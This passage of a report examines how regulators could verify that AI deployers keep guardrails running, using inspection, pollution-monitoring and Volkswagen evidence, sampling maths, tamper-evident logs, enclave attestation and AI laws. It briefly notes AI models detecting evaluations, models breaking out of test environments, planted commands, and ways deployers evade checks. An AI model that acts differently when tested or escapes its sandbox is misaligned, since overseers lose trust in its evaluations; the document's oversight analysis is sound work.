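Several differences could explain why random inspections did more in California. Cal/OSHA randomly selected workplaces only from dangerous industries, and the comparison firms had gone without an inspection for at least two years before the researchers matched them. In Gujarat, the comparison plants had averaged 1.2 inspections in the year before the trial. The California study therefore measured the effect of inspecting firms that might otherwise not have been inspected, while the Gujarat trial measured the effect of inspecting plants more often. Employers also save money when they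 prevent injuries, whereas most of the benefit of cleaner waste water goes to other people. We cannot tell from the two studies how much each difference mattered.

The retailer likewise has its own financial reasons to turn a refund check back on, but an inspector who found that a filter protecting strangers was turned off would need the power to impose a penalty.

### Targeting and chance

Through its Site-Specific Targeting programme, federal OSHA listed some of the most hazardous workplaces in the country and chose among them at random because it couldn't inspect them all. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a plan to study about 29,000 eligible workplaces for roughly $153,000. The cost was low because the researchers would use data that government agencies and others already collected.

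Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report that each random inspection in an OSHA programme prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 per cent reduction. Using machine learning, they estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would reduce injuries most, and nearly as many by inspecting those likely to have the most injuries.

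These two ways of targeting can send inspectors to different workplaces. A slaughterhouse might have many injuries that an inspector can do little about, while a smaller factory might have one unguarded machine that an inspector could get fixed in a day. To learn where visits help, an agency needs data from visits to many kinds of workplace, including ones that looked safe. Random inspections are useful partly because they provide this data, which lets the agency find out where its suspicions are wrong.

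Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, urged OSHA to use machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. But better targeting requires reliable information, some of which comes from the firms themselves. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that turn out to comply fully, and misses some offenders whose rates are low because they report inaccurately or because a hazard hasn't hurt anyone yet. The article describes a project to look for other warning signs, such as financial trouble.

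In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about plants' pollution, though it still targeted inspections much better than chance. A regulator of AI deployers would have worse information at first, since few deployers publish anything about their guardrails. If it chose targets by reported coverage, it would inspect a retailer that truthfully reports 90 per cent and skip one that falsely claims 100. Customer complaints and suppliers' bills would be a better basis for choosing targets, because deployers have less control over them.

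### Penalties that other firms hear about

An inspection can also affect firms the inspector never visits, if they find out what happened. In 2009, OSHA began sending local media and trade publications press releases about employers with large fines. The threshold was generally $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

An employer fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but only the first is above the threshold for a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to estimate how other employers responded to press releases. They complied substantially better after one and had fewer injuries. The building trade magazine JLC reported a 73 per cent improvement in compliance among other facilities. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

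The estimate comes from fines close to the threshold, so publicising much smaller fines might have less effect. The effect also depends on someone reacting to the news. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. A press release about a missing chat filter would matter less to a retailer whose staff and customers didn't care, though its business partners and insurers might care.

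The effect on other employers is still striking, given that reminder letters had no measurable effect in Gujarat or Norway. From a press release, firms learn that the regulator has just punished someone nearby, rather than that it might punish them one day. Publicity cannot replace inspections, because OSHA has to find a violation before it can publicise it.

### When firms know the timetable

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when inspection dates are public. Many particle pollution monitors ran only one day in six to save money, and EPA published the calendar in advance. EPA estimated in 1993 that this schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

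Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on days when monitors were on and days when they were off. Across 1,193 sites with monitors on a six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The schedule is the most likely cause, because weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap near monitors that ran every day, and the gap closed at sites where the authorities had removed the monitor.

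The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7 per cent, when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual legal standard, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean. Pollution seems to have fallen on monitored days without rising on other days, which suggests that somebody was cutting it briefly to lower the monitor's readings.

Local governments may have been involved, because a county with bad readings faces stricter rules and can lose federal road money. They were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. But Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were more likely in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can shift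 production between days.

The evidence conflicts on whether checking more often reduces this problem. Zou found no significant gap in pollution between on and off days at monitors that ran one day in three. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used newer data, from 2014 to 2020, and found that fine-particle pollution near these monitors was about 9 per cent higher when they were off. Its result for monitors that ran one day in six was inconclusive. The inspector general did not find deliberate evasion at any site. EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses. It had already agreed to stop publishing the calendar.

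Keeping the schedule secret doesn't help if the people being checked control the monitor. Local agencies can shut a monitor down for maintenance on a day when they expect bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tested more than 1,300 monitors. In 14 metropolitan areas, it found groups of monitors that showed signs of strategic shutdowns when the authorities had forecast pollution, as the one in Jersey City did.

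A firm may also be able to tell when a check is happening. The inspector general describes how Texas gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. According to a news report, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants the same access, then withdrew it after hearing a similar allegation.

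Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion. Regulators tested new cars in a laboratory using a standard routine, and software in some of the company's diesel cars recognised signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. During the test, the software ran the pollution controls in full, so the laboratory's accurate instruments recorded low emissions. On the road, it scaled the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving, and the EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015.

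Some AI models show signs of detecting evaluations, and a deployer might recognise an inspector's test messages too. Inspectors should therefore send those messages from ordinary accounts, at irregular times, and make them resemble what real customers write. A sample of past requests is harder to evade, because the deployer handled each one before anyone knew which ones an inspector would pick.

### How many requests to check

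Suppose a deployer skips its guardrail on a share *s* of requests, and an inspector picks *n* past requests at random and looks up whether the guardrail ran. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *s* of being a request that the guardrail checked. The probability that all *n* picks are like that is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so the inspector finds at least one skipped request with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

The table shows how many checks the inspector needs.

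| Share of requests skipped | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a small share *s* of requests is skipped, an inspector needs about 3/*s* checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, so rarer failures take more checks to find. If the inspector recognises a skipped request only half the time, the number of checks roughly doubles, from 59 to 119 for a share of 5 per cent.

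The chance that a random sample will reveal a fault hardly depends on the total number of requests, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. The EPA inspector general complained that in one audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency, EPA had examined only about 20 data points, out of an estimated 446,000 for fine particles alone. Twenty random checks would have had a 64 per cent chance of finding a fault that affected 5 per cent of the data, and the chance would have been the same for a dataset ten times the size. For a fault affecting 1 per cent, it would have been only 18 per cent. But EPA instructs auditors in its guidance to pick critical data points, so these probabilities don't describe the actual audit.

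A clean sample doesn't prove that the guardrail always ran. If the retailer handles a million requests a year and 59 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be fairly confident that the guardrail skipped fewer than 50,000 requests. Even after 2,995 clean checks, it could have skipped almost 1,000. An inspector needs a larger sample to estimate how often the guardrail was off than to find out whether it was ever off.

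All of this assumes that an outsider draws the sample from a complete record of requests. If a tenth of the retailer's requests come through the phone app that bypasses the filter, 29 checks from a full list would give a 95 per cent chance of finding the gap. No number of checks from the filter's own log would find it, because the app's requests aren't in that log. An outsider also has to choose the sample, because the retailer could hand over 59 requests that all came from the website.

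Inspectors also need a rule for missing entries. Air agencies generally have to supply readings for at least 75 per cent of scheduled monitoring days, and for some sites that fall short, EPA can fill the gaps with the highest readings reported. An inspector of guardrails could similarly assume the check was skipped whenever a request has no record of one. The deployer would then gain nothing by deleting records of checks, as long as the requests themselves stayed on the list.

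The sample should also cover the whole period being checked. If the retailer turns off its filter on 5 per cent of days, 59 requests from a single day have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, because the filter is either on or off for the whole day. The same number of requests chosen at random from the whole year would have about a 95 per cent chance, assuming traffic is similar from day to day. A single unannounced visit is therefore much weaker evidence than a sample of the year's records.

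### Inspecting deployers

Good sampling makes a violation easy to detect, but whether the retailer runs the filter still depends on how often the regulator inspects it and what happens afterwards. With the earlier £500,000 fine, running the filter made financial sense if the chance of a fine was at least 6 per cent. If the regulator inspects one deployer in ten each year and fines every violator it finds, the chance is above that threshold. If it fines only one in five of those violators, the chance is well below it. As in Gujarat, more inspections would be a poor substitute for acting on the results of existing ones.

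With a fixed number of inspections, targeting the most suspicious deployers will probably catch more violators than choosing at random, but it weakens deterrence for the rest. A regulator that can inspect 100 of 1,000 deployers would give each a 10 per cent chance of a visit if it drew all 100 at random. If it instead used 60 visits on the most suspicious deployers and drew the other 40 at random from the remaining 940, each of those 940 would face a chance of only about 4 per cent. The £500,000 fine would then be too small to deter the retailer, and the regulator would have to raise it to about £705,000 or make more visits.

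Most inspections should probably go where the evidence points, as the Gujarat and OSHA results suggest, as long as enough are random to worry everyone else. The right split depends on how good the evidence is. A regulator that knows little about AI deployers should choose more of its inspections at random at first, and use what it finds to improve its targeting. It should also publicise the penalties, which costs far less than adding visits.

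Deployers that have just passed an inspection should immediately be eligible for random selection again. If an inspection guaranteed two years without another, a deployer could turn off its safety filter the next day and know exactly when to turn it back on.

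## Can a machine record or prove that a check ran?

A guardrail log is only as reliable as the people who can write to it or edit it. To reduce their control, an automatic system can send each record to an outsider before anyone changes it, and some hardware can sign a statement that a particular program handled a particular message. China tried the first, simpler method on air pollution readings. False reporting fell a great deal, but some people who wanted lower readings then started tampering with the sensors.

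### Automatic pollution monitors

Before 2012, environmental bureaus in Chinese cities collected readings from air monitors and passed them to the central government, which did not check them. Local leaders' careers depended partly on the results, and an official could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. The government then connected the monitors to a national network that published readings in real time, and most large cities had joined by the start of 2014.

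*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution at 654 monitoring stations just before and just after the change. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, immediately jumped by 35 per cent of the average reading after the change, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no change in the air on those dates.

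According to the 2020 working version of the study, cities measured PM10 with the same equipment and method as before, so better instruments cannot explain the jump. The difference was that local officials no longer handled the numbers first. The central government could also compare readings from nearby stations, and the system raised an alert when they diverged.

Only 33 of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate had a statistically significant jump in reported PM10, and the jumps tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. The index that the central government used to judge cities depended on PM10 more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had little reason to falsify the other two pollutants.

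Some under-reporting seems to have continued after monitoring was automated. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared government readings from five cities between January 2015 and June 2017 with readings from monitors at American diplomatic buildings. They looked for hours when the two departed from their usual relationship. Chance alone should have produced about 1,012 such hours out of 101,245, but they found 1,390. In about two-thirds of these hours the government reading was unusually low, and this happened more often when the air was very dirty. Shanghai was the only city without an excess of such hours.

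The excess is less than 0.4 per cent of all hours, so the problem is much smaller than the one automation fixed. Weather or faulty instruments could explain some of it, although the same test found nothing suspicious at pairs of stations in Taiwan.

Tampering is certain in two other cities, Xinyu and Xinyang. In 2017 the heads of the local environmental bureaus hired people to stuff cotton yarn into a monitor's sensors and spray them with mist. The network then sent the false readings to Beijing unaltered.

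Factories and power stations have similar devices in their chimneys, called *continuous emission monitors*. In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power stations. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the monitors' readings with satellite data. In regions where the limit fell by half, the monitors showed a drop in sulphur dioxide of about 33 per cent and the satellites 21 per cent. Where the limit fell by seven-eighths, the monitors showed a drop of 51 per cent and the satellites almost none.

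The mismatch appeared where plants had the most reason to cheat, which is suspicious. But only 35 plants were isolated enough for the comparison, and a satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby, so the mismatch does not prove that anyone tampered with a monitor.

By October 2021, Chinese authorities had dealt with 270 cases of firms falsifying automatic monitoring data that year and imposed fines of over 49 million yuan, according to Enviliance's *China's MEE announces violations on false reporting of automated monitoring data*. In a later case, police detained three people over suspected tampering with a carpet company's water monitor, according to Li (2023), *Ministry names companies accused of falsifying pollution data*.

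China has therefore kept outside checks on its automatic monitors. *Chinese industrial air pollution emissions based on the continuous emission monitoring systems* lists quarterly random examinations, comparisons between emission sources to find odd results, and technical validation by third parties. Satellites may let inspectors make fewer visits. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that the number of on-site checks fell by nearly 40 per cent in 2025, while the rate at which they found problems rose. Officials credit satellites and AI, but the rate would also rise if inspectors stopped visiting the firms that looked cleanest.

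Automation stopped officials from editing the readings, but the government still had to trust that the air reaching the sensor was representative. Managers at Kentucky mines allegedly exploited the same weakness by putting accurate dust monitors in clean rooms. The equivalent weak point for a guardrail is the code that decides which requests reach the filter.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A retailer that doesn't want to send its customers' messages to an outsider can send a *hash* instead, a short string of characters computed from the messages. Changing a single letter in the messages gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

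In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose the retailer sends the latest hash to an auditor every hour. If the retailer later changes an entry from March, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. When the auditor recomputes the chain from the retailer's log, the hashes no longer match the ones it received. The retailer therefore can't invent a clean record after an accident, or copy entries from a good month and change the dates.

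The hash shows only that the entries have stayed the same since the auditor received it. The retailer could have written "filter ran" beside a request that it never filtered, or left the request out of the log. It could also keep two logs and show different ones to different people, unless the hashes are public so that everyone can compare them. The auditor has to keep the hashes safe and not help the retailer replace them. Computing hashes costs very little, so storing the log would probably be the main expense.

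### Proof-of-guardrail, step by step

A log would be more convincing if the retailer could not choose what the program wrote in it. Proof-of-guardrail, the system that Jin and colleagues built, comes close to this by running the guardrail in a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave. This is a sealed-off part of a computer where a program runs without the computer's owner being able to read or change its memory. Phones use similar hardware to protect fingerprints. For the retailer's support agent, it would work like this:

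1. The retailer puts the guardrail and its settings inside a wrapper program whose code is public, and starts the program in an enclave. The platform computes a hash of the program, called a *measurement*.
2. The retailer loads its own agent into the wrapper. The agent's instructions stay private, and the measurement doesn't cover them. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.
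3. A customer sends a message *x*, and the agent produces a response *r*. The program computes Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The platform signs an *attestation*, a statement that contains the measurement and this hash. The retailer does not have the signing key, so it cannot forge one.
5. The customer's software checks the signature against the platform's published key. It also computes the measurement from the public code, computes the hash from the message and response, and compares both with the attestation.

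If everything matches, the customer knows that the published guardrail program handled this message and produced this response. The retailer's instructions stay private, and no auditor has to visit.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and the checks caught every change. These basic tests show that the software compares the right things, but did not include an attack on the enclave itself.

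The enclave added 25 to 38 per cent to the time taken by the guardrail and the agent. With a content filter, a reply that would have taken about 2.5 seconds took about 3.4. Each attestation added about another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The experiment also ran without streaming, so a customer would see nothing until the whole reply was ready.

The server cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 price of an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory. Over a year, the retailer would pay about $1,700 instead of $90. If one server could handle the retailer's million requests, the extra cost would be less than 0.2 cents per request. The retailer might lose more money from the delay, as it did in the earlier invented figures.

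The customer still has to trust Amazon, which measures the program and signs the attestation. If a small retailer rents Amazon's servers, the attestation is still an improvement, because Amazon has little reason to lie for the retailer. It would be much less convincing if Amazon were attesting to its own support agent.

In the experiment, the customer also had to trust companies outside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3, the content filter, through an outside service. The attestation could show that the program called the service and followed its verdict, but not that the service ran Llama Guard 3. A deployer could avoid this by running the filter inside an enclave too, which would need more powerful hardware.

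The demonstration on Telegram, a messaging app, had another gap, because the attestation covered the response but not the user's message. A user could confirm that the guardrail had handled the words "Yes, that is safe", but not which question those words answered. The full design allows the attestation to include the message, which fixes this.

None of this makes the filter more accurate. Llama Guard 3's precision *P* and recall *R* on unsafe content combine into a single measure called the F1 score:

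F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = (2 × 0.59 × 0.54) / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. If an imperfect filter missed a harmful reply, the attestation for that reply would be just as valid as the one for a harmless reply.

### Proving a test result

Enclaves can also provide evidence that a system works on a particular test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way for a developer and an auditor to test a model without showing each other their files. The developer encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test questions and code, and both send their files to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. It then adds the statement to a public log.

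A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the audit. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the message, the reply, the model and its score. This prevents a company from having a good model audited and then serving customers a worse one, on purpose or by mistake.

Proof-of-guardrail and attestable audits complement each other. A content filter is a model, so an auditor could test it in an enclave and publish its recall, though that figure would depend on the questions the auditor used. The retailer could then prove that the same filter ran on each reply. Schnabl and colleagues say attestable audits should work for AI systems other than chat models.

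The prototype was slow and expensive because Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. It used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 200-token reply would take nearly two minutes, compared with one second on the GPU.

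Most of that cost comes from the lack of a GPU. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor. Newer GPUs have secure modes, and in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar model on one of them. Secure mode reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 per cent with a single request. The first token of a reply took 9 to 16 per cent longer to arrive. They did not run the full audit procedure, but their results suggest that hardware cost need not be a serious obstacle.

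Every enclave requires the customer to trust its maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves, including by interfering with a computer's memory. An attestation helps customers reject software versions with known flaws, but it doesn't help with flaws that nobody has reported. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that customers can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test questions.

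### Proof without trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. It relies on mathematics rather than trust in the hardware's maker. A deployer would first publish a *commitment* to its filter. The commitment hides the filter's contents but prevents the deployer from swapping them later. For each message, the deployer would then produce a proof that the committed filter gave the stated verdict. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the filter.

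The customer would still have to trust the mathematical assumptions behind the method and the software that implements it, but not Amazon or a chip maker. However, Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and Cai and colleagues also report substantial overhead for large language models. If producing a proof took 1,000 times as long as running the filter, a check that normally takes 0.4 seconds would take about seven minutes.

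That rules out such a proof for live chat with a large filter. It might be practical for a simple rule, such as a limit on refunds, or for a small sample of past requests that an auditor picks after the deployer has committed to its filter and its records. The proof would still cover only the calculation. It could not show that the retailer had sent the customer the reply that the filter approved, unless the customer compared the reply they received with the approved one.

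### Detecting a swapped model

Outsiders can look for some kinds of cheating without the deployer's help. Suppose a company rents a model or a filter over the internet, and the provider secretly substitutes a cheaper one. The customer sees only the replies, but their wording may reveal the substitution.

Cai and colleagues found that identifying a provider's model from its replies was often unreliable. They trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of a compressed version of the same model, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier research had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Asking a model for its name did not help either, because the provider can instruct it to give another one. Another test, which compared whole collections of replies, could detect compression in some large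 models, but not when the provider used the compressed version for only a fifth of requests.

Some providers also return the probability that the model assigned to each token. These probabilities are much more revealing, but they vary slightly between computers, and a provider can stop supplying them.

A newer test works from text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, requires the auditor to have a copy of the model that the provider claims to be using. The auditor runs each reply through this copy and calculates how surprising the copy finds it:

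*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is how surprising the token at position *t* was, *H*ₜ is the expected surprise under the copy's predictions, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. A *z* near zero means the reply is typical of the model. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their replies a little more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for that. It then counts the replies with a *z* above 3 and raises the alarm if there are too many.

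With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting a provider that had swapped the model on 10 per cent of them, in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It wrongly flagged an honest provider at most 6.9 per cent of the time, so an auditor should repeat the test before complaining. The requests cost less than $0.16, and the test also took a few minutes on a GPU.

The test almost always missed one substitute, an older version of the same model, when the provider used its default settings. It also treats some compression as legitimate, so it doesn't solve the problem that made the classifiers fail. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, so the test can't check closed models such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

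These tests are less useful for guardrails than for chat models. A filter may return only "safe" or "unsafe" and a category, which gives an auditor little text to analyse. Testing the agent's replies might reveal that the retailer had switched to a cheaper agent, but not that it had removed a filter that would have let those replies through anyway.

| Method | What it shows | Whom the customer has to trust | Cost |
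|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed the entries after an outsider received the hash | Whoever wrote the entries and whoever keeps the hashes | Very little computing |
| Proof-of-guardrail | A published guardrail program handled this response | The enclave's maker or cloud platform, and any outside service the program uses | 25–38% more delay and a server 18.5 times as expensive in the experiment |
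| Attestable audit | This model got this score on this test and wrote this reply | The enclave's maker or cloud platform, and the auditor's choice of test | About 48 times the cost of a GPU in the prototype, probably far less on newer hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The filter that the deployer committed to gave this verdict | The mathematics and the software | Orders of magnitude slower than an enclave |
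| Model-substitution test | The provider has probably swapped the model | The auditor, who needs a copy of the real model | Under $0.16 and a few GPU minutes for 200 requests |

Of these methods, proof-of-guardrail best suits the retailer's support agent because it covers individual replies and is fast enough for live chat. A tamper-evident log is much easier to add and would already prevent the retailer from rewriting its history.

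### Requests outside the proof

An attestation provides no information about replies that don't have one. If the retailer ran its website's agent in an enclave and its phone app's agent on an ordinary server with no filter, every attestation from the website would still be valid. To measure coverage, an auditor would again need an outside count of requests to compare with the number of attestations. The same applies to actions. If the agent can issue refunds only through the wrapper, all of its refunds pass through the guardrail, but other software at the retailer might issue refunds too.

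Customers could help by refusing to accept replies without an attestation, but few shoppers would do this themselves. Their software could do it for them in a few milliseconds, as long as the retailer did not write it, because a green tick in the retailer's own app is just another statement by the retailer. A business customer whose engineers check attestations with their own tools is in a much better position. If customers get attestations only when they ask, a dishonest deployer has little reason to run the check on anyone else's conversation.

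Somebody also has to decide which measurements to accept. A matching measurement shows that the retailer ran the published program, but most customers can't tell from the code whether it works well. Jin and colleagues expect researchers to establish which open-source guardrails count as best practice. They also warn that a malicious deployer may be able to undermine a guardrail even while proving that the guardrail runs.

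Updates make this harder, because even a harmless change to the program produces a new measurement that somebody has to review. An automatically updated cloud filter, like Amazon's, would need a new published measurement after each update. Otherwise customers would have to either reject honest deployers or accept programs that nobody has examined.

Human approval is even harder to prove. An enclave could sign a statement that an employee clicked "approve" on a £400 refund, but it couldn't prove that the employee had read the request. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers approved a plainly dangerous action. A perfect record of their clicks would still have shown that the approval step ran every time.

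## What outside checking do AI laws and agreements require?

Deployers can adopt attestations or tamper-evident logs voluntarily, but hardly any laws require them to. The rules in force in late 2026 apply outside checks mainly to the few developers that train the most powerful models, known as *frontier* models. A retailer that runs a support agent on one of those models has much lighter duties, and in most places no outsider checks whether its filter is on.

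### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It gives separate duties to deployers and to *providers*, the companies that develop an AI system or model and sell it or put it into use under their own name. Model developers are providers, and a retailer that builds a support agent on a rented model can also count as that agent's provider.

Deployers' main duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams, scores borrowers or decides who gets public benefits. Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer of such a system to:

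- follow the provider's instructions, and have trained people with enough authority oversee the system;
- watch how the system performs, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell employees before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

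A deployer breaks the law if it switches off a filter or approval step that the provider's instructions call for, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that the check is running. National authorities can demand a deployer's logs, though the deployer may have lawfully deleted half of the past year's logs.

Some deployers, including public bodies, lenders and life insurers, must also assess for themselves how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it, and send the results to the authority.

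These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year in the Digital Omnibus package postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The retailer's support agent would probably not be high-risk, because answering questions about parcels isn't on the list. Customers have to know they are dealing with a machine, but the Act has no rule about the agent's content filter. If the retailer also used AI to sort job applications, it would have all the duties above for that system but still none for the filter.

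### Providers that assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does this alone. It examines its own quality controls and technical files, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers the system in an EU database.

Providers need an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, in two main cases. The first is when they provide a biometric system, such as face recognition, and have not fully followed the official technical standards. The second is when they provide AI for a product whose own safety law already requires an outside assessment, as is common with medical devices. A provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk even if it is for a listed use, as long as it writes down its reasons and hands them over on request.

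The Norwegian importers' self-audits revealed far fewer violations than visits did, so this arrangement could also miss violations. A provider's declaration is firmer than those self-audits, though, because a named person signs it and the company must keep the supporting technical files.

A provider or deployer that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving the authorities misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case.

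A medium-sized retailer with a turnover of €40 million would therefore risk a fine of €1.2 million for switching off a required check and another €400,000 for lying about it. Suppose the authority asks about the check and would impose the full €1.2 million if the retailer admitted the breach. Lying would cost €1.6 million if the authority found out and nothing if it didn't, so the expected fine is lower for lying when the chance of discovery is below 75 per cent (1.2 / 1.6). Authorities can reduce the fine for a company that cooperates, which would lower this threshold.

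### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

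Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that misleads the Commission faces the same maximum, which is higher than the maximum for a deployer that misleads a national authority.

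This is the most intrusive official check in the laws described here, because the regulator can examine the model without relying on the developer's test results. But evaluating a model wouldn't show whether a retailer had connected a filter to it.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit. The law has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects employees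 who report dangers.

SB 53 does, however, prohibit a large developer from making materially false or misleading claims about whether it follows its own framework, unless the claims were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. If a firm complies only when the cost is no more than *pF*, the probability of discovery times the fine, that fine would not justify a safeguard costing $5 million a year even if discovery were certain. The state might count several violations, and bad publicity could cost far more than the fine, but the law relies heavily on companies caring about these risks.

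New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement.

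Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The results will depend a great deal on how the auditors are hired, since the Gujarat experiment showed that auditors can invent readings for years even when the law requires companies to commission audits.

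### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but the agencies cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

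A broader agreement followed on 29 September, after developers had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Its text fits on one page. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" have four layers of controls and audits:

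- *Internal controls* that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
- *An internal team* that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- *An external auditor or evaluator* that assesses, in the accord's words, "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes this clause.
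- *An independent committee of the board* that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

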